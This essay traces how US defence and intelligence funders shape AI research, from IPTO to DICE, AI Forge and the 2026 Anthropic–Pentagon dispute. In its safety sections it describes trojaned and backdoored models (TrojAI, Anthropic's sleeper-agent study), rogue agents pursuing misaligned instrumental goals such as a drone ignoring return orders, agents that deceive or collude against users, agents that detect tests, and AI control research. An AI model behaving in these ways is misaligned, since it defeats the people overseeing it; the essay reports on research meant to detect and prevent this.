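The Pentagon uses the term "human-machine teaming" for people and AI systems working together. In 2020 a call for postdoctoral fellows asked for ways to estimate a person's emotions from a camera worn on their own head. Because the camera could not see its wearer's face, the program would have to rely on speech, head movements and other people's reactions. Widder and colleagues point out that even reading emotions from faces is scientifically doubtful. In 2022 DARPA said it expected more autonomous systems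 to speed up missions, reduce soldiers' mental work and keep them farther from danger.

Other calls dealt with spreading command among many units. In 2019 DARPA asked for ideas for "Mosaic Warfare", in which many crewed and uncrewed machines would share the steps of finding, tracking and attacking a target. Mosaic Warfare would distribute information rather than bring it to a few centres, as SAGE did, so the military's idea of good command has changed a good deal since the 1950s.

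Armies will always want reconnaissance, so the persistence of these themes doesn't by itself show that they steered research. Shops, carmakers and security firms also want cameras that recognise actions, so researchers could have taken up that problem without DARPA. But they probably wouldn't have used the checkpoint and the soldier as examples, and examples influence which data people collect and which mistakes they worry about.

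### IPTO returns

In May 2026 DARPA's Information Innovation Office took back the name Information Processing Techniques Office (DARPA, 2026). Its director, Patrick Lincoln, said the office was building on the original IPTO's legacy, but it treats applicants very differently from the way Licklider's did.

DARPA published the revived office's general invitation for proposals, *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide* (2026), in June. Officials first check that a proposal shows originality, "depth of mission understanding, and operational realism". They reject generic text that lacks "mission-specific synthesis", a rule that may be aimed partly at the kind of padded proposals that chatbots write. They then score the remaining proposals on four criteria. Scientific merit counts most, followed by relevance to DARPA's mission.

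In the 1970s, DARPA staff wrote the military justifications. Applicants now write their own, and one who cannot may be rejected before anybody scores the science. The law that replaced the Mansfield Amendment set only a minimum standard of military relevance. Reviewers now score relevance, so it can also decide between two proposals of equal quality.

The office's priorities can change quickly. DARPA's *Information Innovation Office (I2O) Office-Wide* (2025) appeared seven months before the June call. It had four themes, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Researchers ask industry for enabling technologies in artificial intelligence*: AI, secure and adaptable software, offensive and defensive cyber security, and "fighting in the information domain". The June call had three: AI, security and privacy, and "resilient megasystems" such as power grids and supply chains. If researchers'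 later proposals shift towards power grids, that will be some evidence that the stated purpose matters, because the same office issued both calls.

Wording can also change when the research requested does not. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). IPTO's web page now has the same paragraph about AI as the June call, with "SI" in place of "AI". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some other agencies still use the old term. A study that counted words would suggest that DARPA's interests changed suddenly that autumn, although it was still asking for the same research. The 2026 calls also refer to the Department of War, a secondary name that the Defense Department adopted under an order of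 September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

Not every call specifies a military use. In April 2026 DARPA's Defense Sciences Office asked for the mathematics needed to understand and speed up scientific discovery by AI agents, which are programs that plan and act for themselves over many steps. The topic could have come from a university mathematics department. DARPA's summary (2026) mentions no military use, though proposers may still have to supply one.

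### DICE and Licklider's symbiosis

Of the new IPTO's calls, DARPA's *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026) is the most closely connected to command and control. DARPA says that AI agents already work on software, legal tasks and cyber operations, and that teams of specialised agents can outperform a single larger model. But it warns that most teams depend on a central planner, which becomes a bottleneck as the team grows and can bring down the whole team if it fails.

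DARPA wants each agent to have an adaptor, software that negotiates with the other agents about who does what and which reports to believe. The adaptor should also keep the agent to its assigned role over thousands of steps. Suppose ten drones are searching a valley when three lose contact and a fourth, which an enemy has tampered with, starts sending false reports. The remaining six should notice, discount the false reports and divide up the valley again without waiting for orders.

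The programme is due to last three years. In the first nine months, the teams compete against a system with a central planner. After that, they compete against one another in simulations, and DARPA drops some teams based on the results. It expects researchers to publish most of the work and release their code, though some will need its permission first. G2Xchange, a site that reproduces federal notices, lists the call under a purchasing code for basic research, which may not match the Pentagon's budget category.

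Licklider also objected to machines that could only follow instructions fixed in advance. DARPA complains that central planning and scripted workflows are "too slow, too rigid, and too predictable" for future wars. But Licklider gave the computer only the routine work, whereas in DICE people set the goal and the limits, and the machines do much of the rest. DARPA wants them to carry out long missions "without a human explicitly directing every action while remaining under human control". A commander who isn't directing each action can control them mainly by setting limits beforehand or by stepping in.

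Both proposals cite the speed of war, which DARPA expects to unfold "at machine speed". The need for speed was used in 1960 to justify putting a person at the console, and in 2026 to justify taking people out of most decisions. DICE is closer to the automated command that Licklider had told the Air Force not to expect soon. Military need therefore did not determine the design, and researchers' estimates of what machines could do probably mattered more.

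DARPA suggests that similar teams of agents could respond to natural disasters or advance scientific discovery. A researcher who already studies cooperation among agents could apply without changing their research question much. But the tests would still affect the research, because a method that works well among honest agents but poorly against saboteurs would probably lose.

### The proposals nobody sees

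We can't tell what researchers wanted to do before they read a call for proposals from the call itself, which lists what officials asked for, or from published papers, which describe what the winners did. To find that out, someone would have to collect first drafts, the officials' replies, the final proposals and the papers that followed, including drafts that were dropped or rejected.

Suppose computer scientists send DARPA their ideas, and some revise them after the agency replies. If a group rewrites its introduction but keeps the same experiments, the military purpose has changed only the wording, but if a group that planned to study street scenes now studies drone photographs, the military purpose has changed the research. DARPA is also choosing topics if its officials reject ideas citing a lack of military relevance and the National Science Foundation later funds them, but it is mainly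 selecting for quality if they reject weak ideas for scientific reasons.

DARPA's procedures already create most of these records. Applicants to DICE can first send a short abstract, and DARPA replies by encouraging or discouraging a full proposal and giving its reasons. The office-wide call requires an abstract, and only applicants DARPA then invites may submit a full proposal. The law requires the department to list its grants on a public website, but DARPA does not post the summaries of grant proposals it refuses. It advises applicants to talk to a programme manager before they submit anything, so an idea may change in a phone call that leaves no record.

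Another DARPA programme, AI Forge, has produced a partial record of what universities want. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) asked each university to rank three research areas by interest, and DARPA's *AI Forge* reports nearly 130 responses. But DARPA had already defined the programme's research challenges at a workshop with eight AI companies and more than fifteen government AI officers. It accepted only one response per university, which the administration had to approve, and none from individual professors.

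Researchers keep their drafts and rejection letters, so a historian could ask for them. Those with a grievance might be more willing to share than those still hoping for a grant. Even a few dozen complete files would help, because each would show a project before and after the sponsor's reply.

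## Which AI safety research defence and intelligence agencies pay for

The universities that answered DARPA's AI Forge survey offered to work on problems that AI safety researchers also study, such as how to tell what a model is doing internally and how to stop an agent that misbehaves. Safety research is meant to prevent harm from AI systems. It includes research on making systems pursue what their developers and users intend (alignment) and on gathering evidence that a system will perform as specified, even under attack (assurance).

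American defence and intelligence agencies have paid for a good deal of AI safety research since 2017, but with different dangers in mind. Suppose a driverless supply truck ends up in a ditch. An enemy may have altered the road markings, or the images used to train the truck's vision system may not have included snow. The soldier on board may have stopped watching because the truck had never needed help before. Or the truck may have learned in training that leaving the road shortens the journey. A researcher would run a different experiment to study each cause, so the danger a funder names affects what researchers learn.

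### People who trust the wrong machine

In August 2016 DARPA asked for research on Explainable AI, and the teams it funded worked from 2017 to 2021. A neural network could identify a rocket launcher in a photograph without giving a reason, and DARPA feared that analysts would follow bad advice or ignore good advice. The teams built programs that produced explanations for their results, for instance by marking the part of the picture that mattered most, and then compared how well people worked with and without the explanations.

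David Gunning, who started the programme, reviewed the results with colleagues in 2021. People preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved their work only when the task was hard enough for them to need help. Explanations helped most when the AI was wrong, and complicated ones could get in the way. DARPA had first paid for explanations to correct misplaced trust in AI. By 2026 it was warning researchers that automatic explanations could be fluent but false, and could create "a dangerous sense of over-trust".

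In the Moment, which DARPA began in 2022, deals with decisions that have no agreed right answer, such as which casualty a medic should treat first. One medic might always start with the most badly hurt, and another with whoever was most likely to survive. The teams gave experienced people and a computer program the same scenarios, then measured how closely the program's choices resembled a particular person's. DARPA wanted to know whether people would more readily hand decisions to a program that made choices like theirs.

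DARPA uses "alignment" to mean that a program's decisions resemble a person's, a narrower meaning than alignment researchers usually intend. A program can copy a medic's priorities in a hundred scenarios and behave oddly in the next. People may also trust a program because its decisions match theirs, even when both are wrong.

### Systems that fail on their own

Assured Autonomy, which began in 2017, was about vehicles and aircraft that learn from examples. Engineers usually certify aircraft software by checking it against a written specification, but nobody writes the rules that a neural network follows. One team tested an experimental Boeing system that used such a network to steer an aircraft along a runway's centre line. The researchers used a computer to search simulated runs for conditions that made the aircraft stray from the line, and in some of them it left the runway. They traced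 the causes and removed several of the failures by retraining the network. This kind of search can find failures but cannot show that none remain.

Through AI Quantified, a 2024 programme, DARPA looks for mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can and cannot do. It aims to predict success on a whole class of problems, because a benchmark score covers only the questions in the benchmark.

CLARA followed in 2026. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*, it combines machine learning with automated reasoning, in which a program derives conclusions from explicit rules. The expert systems of the 1980s worked this way, and although they were brittle, people could check their rules. Neural networks handle unexpected situations better but are much harder to check. Granted's *Every DARPA AI Program You Can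 Apply To in 2026*, a guide for applicants, lists awards of up to $2 million over 24 months.

DARPA also tells applicants to its revived IPTO that it prefers to make software resilient through formal methods, which produce proofs that a computer can check. A proof covers only what the specification states. An engineer can specify that one program must never read another's memory, but nobody knows how to specify everything a commander would want a machine to do.

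### Adversaries

In 2019 DARPA announced GARD, short for Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, to defend AI systems against people who alter the images or sounds the systems receive. Many earlier defences had worked only against the attacks they were designed for. GARD's teams released a public test bed and datasets so that outsiders could check whether a claimed defence worked. In 2024 DARPA passed the tools to the Pentagon's central AI office. Through a later programme, SABER, which began in 2025, DARPA wants to create a team that can assess how well the AI in battlefield equipment withstands attack.

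The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) is the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA. In 2019 it began TrojAI, a program to detect whether someone has hidden a behaviour in a trained model that a particular input will trigger. An agency that buys or downloads a model usually cannot inspect its training data. NIST prepared large sets of clean and tampered models and scored the teams' detectors on public leaderboards, as it had scored speech recognition decades earlier. Some detectors examined the numbers inside a model, and others tried to reconstruct the triggering input. The researchers also found that ordinary models sometimes have similar weaknesses that nobody planted.

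TrojAI is useful beyond its original purpose because inspecting a model that somebody has tampered with is similar to inspecting one that conceals aims of its own. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic planted hidden behaviour in language models to imitate a deceptive AI, and found that standard safety training often failed to remove it. But a detector trained on tampered models may miss a goal that arose by itself, because nobody knows what trace such a goal would leave.

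Researchers in IARPA's BENGAL program, which dates from 2024, study the risks for analysts who use language models: biased answers, invented facts, leaks of sensitive information, and sources that an adversary has corrupted.

### Systems with goals of their own

None of the programmes before 2026 was mainly about AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. That year the idea appeared in several of DARPA's calls. The revived IPTO's general call has one sentence on it, about reducing "risks of misalignment of machine actions and human interests". DICE, DARPA's project on decentralised teams of agents, is mainly a capability programme, but DARPA wrote in a notice on it that a team should withstand "rogue" agents that "might develop misaligned instrumental goals". An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. For example, a drone told to keep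 watching a road might start ignoring orders to return for fuel.

A small-business topic from September 2026 addresses the problem more directly. Granted's *DARPA & Defense* describes a simulated auction market for measuring whether AI agents deceive, collude against or manipulate the people they serve. The measurements must be made without looking inside the models. A company can get $300,000 for a first phase, or $1.8 million if it goes straight to the second.

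AI Forge covers safety research most fully. Its June 2026 roadmap sets 15 research challenges in three areas: interpretability (understanding why a model behaves as it does), control, and robustness against attack. One challenge is to contain agents that may be untrustworthy, including an AI scientist that behaves harmfully. Another is to design tests that agents cannot cheat by recognising they are being tested, and to probe for deception and goals that drift over time.

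The idea for AI Forge came from outside DARPA. In 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, urged the government to name AI assurance and security as research priorities in its forthcoming AI Action Plan. The plan, published that July, called for a DARPA-led programme on the three areas AI Forge now covers. The federation may not have been the cause, since others were lobbying for similar things. But the sequence fits the earlier history, in which civilians usually proposed the work and then found a military sponsor.

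Some of the researchers' terms changed meaning as agencies adopted them. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described goal misgeneralisation, in which a program keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. They trained a program on a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program still dodged obstacles skilfully but ran past the coin to the end. DARPA defines the term as a learned capability that fails catastrophically in a new situation, which is closer to an ordinary breakdown. The meaning of "AI control" has widened. Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research, a safety organisation, used it in 2023 for safeguards that hold even if a model is trying to defeat them. In the roadmap it covers any technique for making AI "reliably execute human intent".

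A team could meet DARPA's definition by making a system more dependable, without studying the cases that worried the researchers who coined the terms. The challenge on containing untrustworthy agents partly addresses this because it keeps the researchers' original idea.

A letter from DARPA's programme manager, reproduced in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, offered universities projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to a year. The people who posted the announcement on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers, welcomed the programme as a way to get their research into government and military use. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed no active projects or published results. DARPA's second set of challenges, on GovSignals, has nine instead of 15, adds a fourth area called assurance, and includes the control of AI that does research and development by itself.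 A roadmap that changes every six months can keep up with the field, but it suits a company better than a doctoral student, who needs a question that lasts for years.

| Danger named | Programmes, with the year each was announced or began |
| --- | --- |
| **An adversary** | GARD (2019), TrojAI (2019), BENGAL (2024, in part), SABER (2025) |
| **An unreliable system** | Assured Autonomy (2017), AI Quantified (2024), BENGAL (2024, in part), CLARA (2026) |
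| **A user who trusts wrongly** | Explainable AI (2016), In the Moment (2022) |
| **A system with unintended goals** | DICE (2026, in part), the auction-market topic (2026), AI Forge (2026, along with the other three) |

The agencies started with failures that a commander or analyst would recognise, as the steering view predicts. In 2026 they also took up the problem of AI systems pursuing unintended goals, a concern that came from alignment researchers, who had been writing about it for years. This fits the view that each side enlists the other.

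### Funders with other purposes

Britain's AI Security Institute, a civilian body in the government's technology department, runs the Alignment Project, a fund solely for alignment research. By February 2026 the fund had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Its first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries. The institute offers up to £1 million per project and describes the fund's backers as a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropists.

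*UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, so fewer than one in 13 succeeded. Mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists won grants alongside computer scientists. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, which is working on an AI meant to explain the world without acting in it. A military sponsor would have less reason to want such a system.

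Even this civilian fund has a purpose besides safety. At its launch in July 2025, the UK government said that solving alignment would remove "one of the largest barriers to AI adoption" and help Britain compete. The organisers of AI Forge make a similar argument. The National Science Foundation says that research on interpretability, control and robustness could speed up adoption by industry and federal agencies. Governments evidently like to present safety as a way to use AI sooner, whether or not they have military uses in mind.

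Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a civilian agency modelled partly on DARPA, is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI. Researchers are developing mathematical languages for describing a system, stating what must never happen in it, and proving that a particular AI controller will never cause it. For a power grid, the description would cover how current flows, and the rule might be that no line carries more than its limit. A small, trusted program would then check the proof, so that nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. The method closely resembles DARPA's formal methods. ARIA's *Funded projects* now gives the aim as verifying critical systems with fleets of AI agents, and the agency is inviting applications for a cybersecurity track. A funder without a military mission has also moved towards security, probably because cyber attacks are an urgent danger that proofs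 can address.

In 2023 NSF, the main civilian funder in the United States, ran its own programme on safe learning systems with Open Philanthropy (a large foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving), and announced $10.9 million in awards that October. NSF now sponsors AI Forge with DARPA. Erwin Gianchandani, a senior NSF official, said that AI Forge would advance "AI capabilities for the benefit of U.S. national security". In 1970 Congress wanted NSF to pay for more basic research so that universities would depend less on the Pentagon. In AI Forge, NSF works with DARPA for the Pentagon's purpose, though it still funds other computing research separately.

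Philanthropists' aims also shape the research they fund. When Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical safety research in early 2025, it asked for work on deceptive models and on ways to look inside them, because it worried about catastrophes caused by very capable AI. It could fund this work years before DARPA's calls mentioned it, without asking how the results would help a soldier. But a researcher mainly worried about unfair treatment of welfare applicants would have found as little funding there as in DARPA's calls.

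### From "safety" to "security"

Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute after the first international summit on AI safety in November 2023, and both renamed theirs in 2025. The British institute became the AI Security Institute that February (Cummings 2026, *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*). Ministers said it would focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyber attacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

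The change narrowed the institute's work in that respect but did not reduce its support for alignment research, and it launched the Alignment Project five months later. The institute also awarded 20 grants of up to £200,000 each for research on protecting hospitals, markets and other systems that use AI. It had announced that scheme in 2024, under its old name, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* still calls it "systemic AI safety".

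The American change came in June 2025 and was more openly political. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security". Yet the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* lists mostly national security tasks for the new centre, and the list does not include the word "safety". The centre would test for "demonstrable risks", such as help with cyber attacks or chemical weapons, compare American AI with that of rivals, and look for hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems, the problem TrojAI had worked on.

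MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. The centre's output partly supports this. Before the change, according to NIST, the institute drafted guidelines on managing misuse, tested a model with the British before its release, and helped convene an international network of safety institutes. After the change, the centre continued to work with Britain, but it also began assessing Chinese models, including two from DeepSeek and two from Z.ai, and the network replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation, and science".

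In autumn 2026 the centre changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The tasks listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are almost word for word those of 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The name changed because of the President's order on terminology, not because of any view about safety. *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA hurrying to make the same substitution.

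A change in who runs the centre may matter more. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the President's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. The same month, the President made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, coordinator of the government's AI policy. The centre also helps test the most advanced AI systems before release, so these officials could affect what companies have to show. In June, the House Science Committee (2026) drafted a bill that would give the centre a basis in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

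Britain and the United States provide a small version of the experiment proposed earlier, in which a sponsor changes its stated purpose but continues the funding. In Britain, bias research lost its place while alignment research grew. In the United States, the tests turned towards foreign competitors. Researchers in both countries continued to measure dangerous capabilities, as they had already been doing under the name of safety.

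### How much goes to safety

Nobody has a reliable figure for how much the world, or even one government, spends on AI safety compared with capability research. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, put US federal spending on AI research at roughly $3 billion a year (SCSP, 2024). It warned that agencies do not report this spending in a standard or timely way, and it did not separate safety from capability. DARPA's "AI Next" campaign, announced in 2018 at more than $2 billion over several years, also mixed the two.

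Spending on AI capability is clearly many times larger than spending on safety, but the exact ratio depends on what one counts. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University found that about 2 per cent of AI papers published between 2017 and 2022 were about safety. People who track grants estimate that philanthropists spent a little over $100 million on safety research in 2024. SCSP cites a forecast that training a single leading model would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

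Suppose an agency spends $100 million on AI: $10 million on alignment, $30 million on reliability and resistance to attack, and $60 million on making systems more capable. Its safety share is 10 per cent if only alignment counts and 40 per cent if reliability does too. Whether Explainable AI and GARD count as safety research is disputed, because a more reliable targeting system is both safer for its users and more capable. DICE belongs mostly with capability, though some of its researchers will work on rogue agents.

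Company spending is a bigger gap in the figures, because companies do not publish comparable accounts of what their safety teams cost, including computing time. Paper counts also miss any safety work that companies keep private. Dollar totals understate the value of small grants that come with access to expensive models, as AI Forge's grants are meant to.

### The charge of capture

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that military use is weakening what "safety" means. They mainly accuse AI companies and "AI safety" organisations, not DARPA, of borrowing safety-engineering terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" and stripping them of their meaning. They think this helps the armed forces adopt AI systems that would fail the older tests.

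The argument starts with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr separated the technical question of how likely a system is to kill people from the political question of how much of that risk a society will accept. He thought that in a democracy experts should only measure the risk, and the public's representatives should decide what was acceptable. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, about equal to the risks of ordinary life. Engineers could then work out whether a reactor met that limit.

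Khlaaf and Myers West say that nobody has made that decision for AI, so companies have made it themselves, citing a race with China and speculative threats to human survival. They also argue that a lower error rate than the average soldier's does not make an AI system safe enough, because it fails in different and less predictable ways than a person. Weak military safety standards can also spread to civilian equipment, because engineers borrow them.

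AI Forge provides some support for Khlaaf and Myers West's charge, although they wrote before it existed. DARPA asks for estimates of rare but catastrophic failures, as a safety engineer would, but does not state how rare they must be. In one challenge, it takes the position that the benefits of systems that keep learning in the field "outweigh the risks", and asks researchers to solve the resulting security problems. It treats the political question as settled and does not ask whether such systems should be kept out of weapons. In other challenges, it asks for agents that people can contain or pause without disrupting the mission, but sometimes an agent can be safe only if the mission stops.

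DARPA replies that commercial companies neglect this work because it has no immediate payoff. It also says openly that a focus on security and reliability "helps steer the broader AI community" towards capabilities that matter for defence. DARPA is right that companies neglect some of the work. Few would pay to stop an agent leaking data between levels of military secrecy, or to establish what evidence a certifying official should demand. TrojAI's years of public testing also had no obvious commercial sponsor when the programme began. The claim is much weaker for interpretability and control in general, which AI companies, philanthropists and the British government all support. But the Alignment Project turned down hundreds of applicants, which suggests that those fields could use more money from any source.

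Defence agencies have also been stricter about evidence than many other funders. They paid for independent tests of hidden behaviour in models and for searches that found ways to make an aircraft leave a simulated runway, and both could embarrass the people who built the systems. This is evidence against the idea that military funding always leads to weaker safety research. But measuring a risk precisely doesn't answer Starr's question of who may decide to accept it.

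The agencies' choices also leave gaps, as the Navy's did in oceanography. None of AI Forge's 15 challenges concerns unfair decisions about jobs or benefits, or the effect of a chatbot on a distressed user. Other funders can pay for that research, and the military is not an obvious funder for it. The risk that it goes unfunded is greater where governments have few other programmes. In the United States, for example, NSF's newest offer of money to professors for AI safety research comes with DARPA's list of problems.

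## Whether the Pentagon can still steer AI when companies pay for most of it

ARPA once supplied as much as 80 per cent of the money for AI research, so a computer scientist whom IPTO turned down had few other sources of funding. Companies now build the most capable AI systems with money from investors and customers, and the Pentagon is one customer among many. Unlike a patron, who pays for work that might not happen otherwise, a customer usually buys something already made for other people and can only ask for changes or buy elsewhere. If the Pentagon is now just a customer, IPTO's history may be a poor guide to AI today.

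A customer can have great influence over a seller that depends on it, though. IBM, for example, waited for promises from military customers before it built its first production computer. The Pentagon's ability to steer AI therefore depends on how much the leading companies need its business, and on what it can do to them besides taking that business away.

### The sums

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which tests drones and the software that lets many of them work together. The group had received $225.9 million the year before, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. The request was about 16 per cent of the Pentagon's total research and development request for fiscal 2027, which the Congressional Research Service puts at $343.7 billion.

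A budget of that size would put the Pentagon's spending on the same scale as the companies'. Alphabet, which owns Google, reported $52.5 billion of capital spending for 2024, mostly on servers and data centres. But the group's role differs from IPTO's. It took over Replicator, a Biden administration project to acquire thousands of cheap drones. The Pentagon classed the whole request as research and development, but Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped to present it, said that such money can also buy equipment, though not usually in large lots. Officials described the plan only broadly, so the share meant for AI is unclear. Much of the money would probably have gone on buying and testing drones.

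Only $1 billion of the request was in the Pentagon's regular, or base, budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple majority in each chamber of Congress pass a spending bill. Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, said the department preferred this route for one-time increases and for technology that changes quickly, partly because it would have more freedom over when to spend the money.

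| Money | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| **Defense Department funds for university computing research, fiscal 2024** | $1.15 billion |
| **All federal AI research, per year (SCSP's estimate)** | about $3 billion |
| **Autonomous Warfare Group, fiscal 2026** | $225.9 million |
| **Autonomous Warfare Group, fiscal 2027 request** | $54.6 billion, of which $1 billion in the base budget |
| **Pentagon agreements with AI companies, 2025** | up to $200 million each |
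| **Alphabet's capital spending, 2024** | $52.5 billion |

These figures cover different years and different things. Alphabet's data centres also run its search engine and serve outside customers, and companies do not publish what they spend on AI research alone. Better accounting would not close the gap, though. Even the largest possible payment under one of the 2025 agreements would have covered only about a day and a half of Alphabet's capital spending.

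### What Congress did with the request

*How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon's FY27 spending plans* (McDougal, 2026) reports that by August 2026 three of the four congressional committees that write defence bills had released their versions, and none included the reconciliation money. The House Appropriations Committee gave the group the $1 billion from the base budget. Republicans were working on a smaller reconciliation bill with $60 billion for the Pentagon, mainly to replace munitions used in the war with Iran.

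The Senate's appropriators proposed more. *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' summary of their bill, lists an additional $3 billion for the group, spread across the armed services. If this comes on top of the $1 billion, the total is $4 billion, or about 7 per cent of the request. The committee wanted regular yearly funding, arguing in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that the Pentagon would not make progress through "one-time infusions of cash alone". Neither chamber's figure is final. The government is running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December 2026 (Heckman, 2026, *House defers potential shutdown with a stopgap spending bill*), and such laws normally hold programmes near the previous year's level.

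Interest in military AI has continued even though companies now pay for most AI work. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to create a combatant command for autonomous systems, which would be one of the top-level headquarters that direct American forces.

Even $1 billion would be more than four times what the group had in 2026, and it could matter a great deal to a company that makes military drones and has few other buyers. Hurst said the group was already working alongside companies, testing their products and "giving them live feedback". That gives it influence close to what IPTO had over Engelbart, because the buyer is present while the engineers are still deciding what to build. A company whose language model serves millions of office workers has much less reason to redesign it for the same money.

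### "Any lawful use"

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic was to spend two years helping the department fit AI into its work. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and their own versions, called Claude Gov, since March 2025. Anthropic had also gone through 18 months of vetting to obtain a Top Secret clearance. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists these facts as undisputed.

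Anthropic's contracts came with a usage policy. By January 2026 the military version allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, which Anthropic restricted for ordinary customers. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", meaning the use of Claude to kill without a person making the decision.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Defense Secretary), issued an AI strategy for the department. Its section on responsible AI was titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services, which lets the department use a system for anything the law allows and bars the seller from adding its own limits.

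The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 restricted which research the Pentagon could pay for. Hegseth's instruction was, on paper, a rule about sales. It limited what a seller could forbid and did not require any company to do any research.

### Anthropic's refusal

The department had already asked Anthropic for this in the autumn of 2025, during talks about a wider release of Claude on a Pentagon platform. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous killing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, exchanged emails and draft wording for three months.

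Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep sabotaged equipment out of military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

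Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth made a formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here." OpenAI had meanwhile announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon.

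### What each side argued

The department mainly argued that a supplier should have no say in military decisions, because elected officials and the officers under them answer for those decisions. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic had offered to grant exceptions to its limits if officials called when they needed one. If a ship's crew wanted software to fire on incoming aircraft faster than anyone could approve each shot, an officer might then have to phone the company during the attack.

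Michael also pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Press reports said that Anthropic had raised the matter with the software contractor Palantir after the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. This made Michael worry that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Anthropic said this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to the use of Claude in the operation.

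Anthropic presented its limits as a judgement about its own product. Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the government makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier.

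The department's argument about authority is a good reason to buy from another company, and neither side denied that it could. It is a weaker reason to stop a contractor from using Claude for non-military work, as Hegseth's announcement would have done. Anthropic's argument about reliability is strong for autonomous weapons, because a company knows its model's failures better than a customer does. On surveillance, Anthropic was partly arguing about what the law should be, and it has no special authority on that question.

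### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two different laws. On 27 August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. The law in that case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. The department first suggested that Anthropic could reach into Claude during an operation and disable it. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down a model once the department has it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued instead that it could not trust the company.

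The judge concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them, which violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. She noted that Hegseth had threatened, only days before the ban, to treat the company as essential to national security. The government was also discussing with Anthropic how to use Mythos, a newer model with strong cybersecurity skills. Those talks are hard to explain if officials believed the company was a saboteur.

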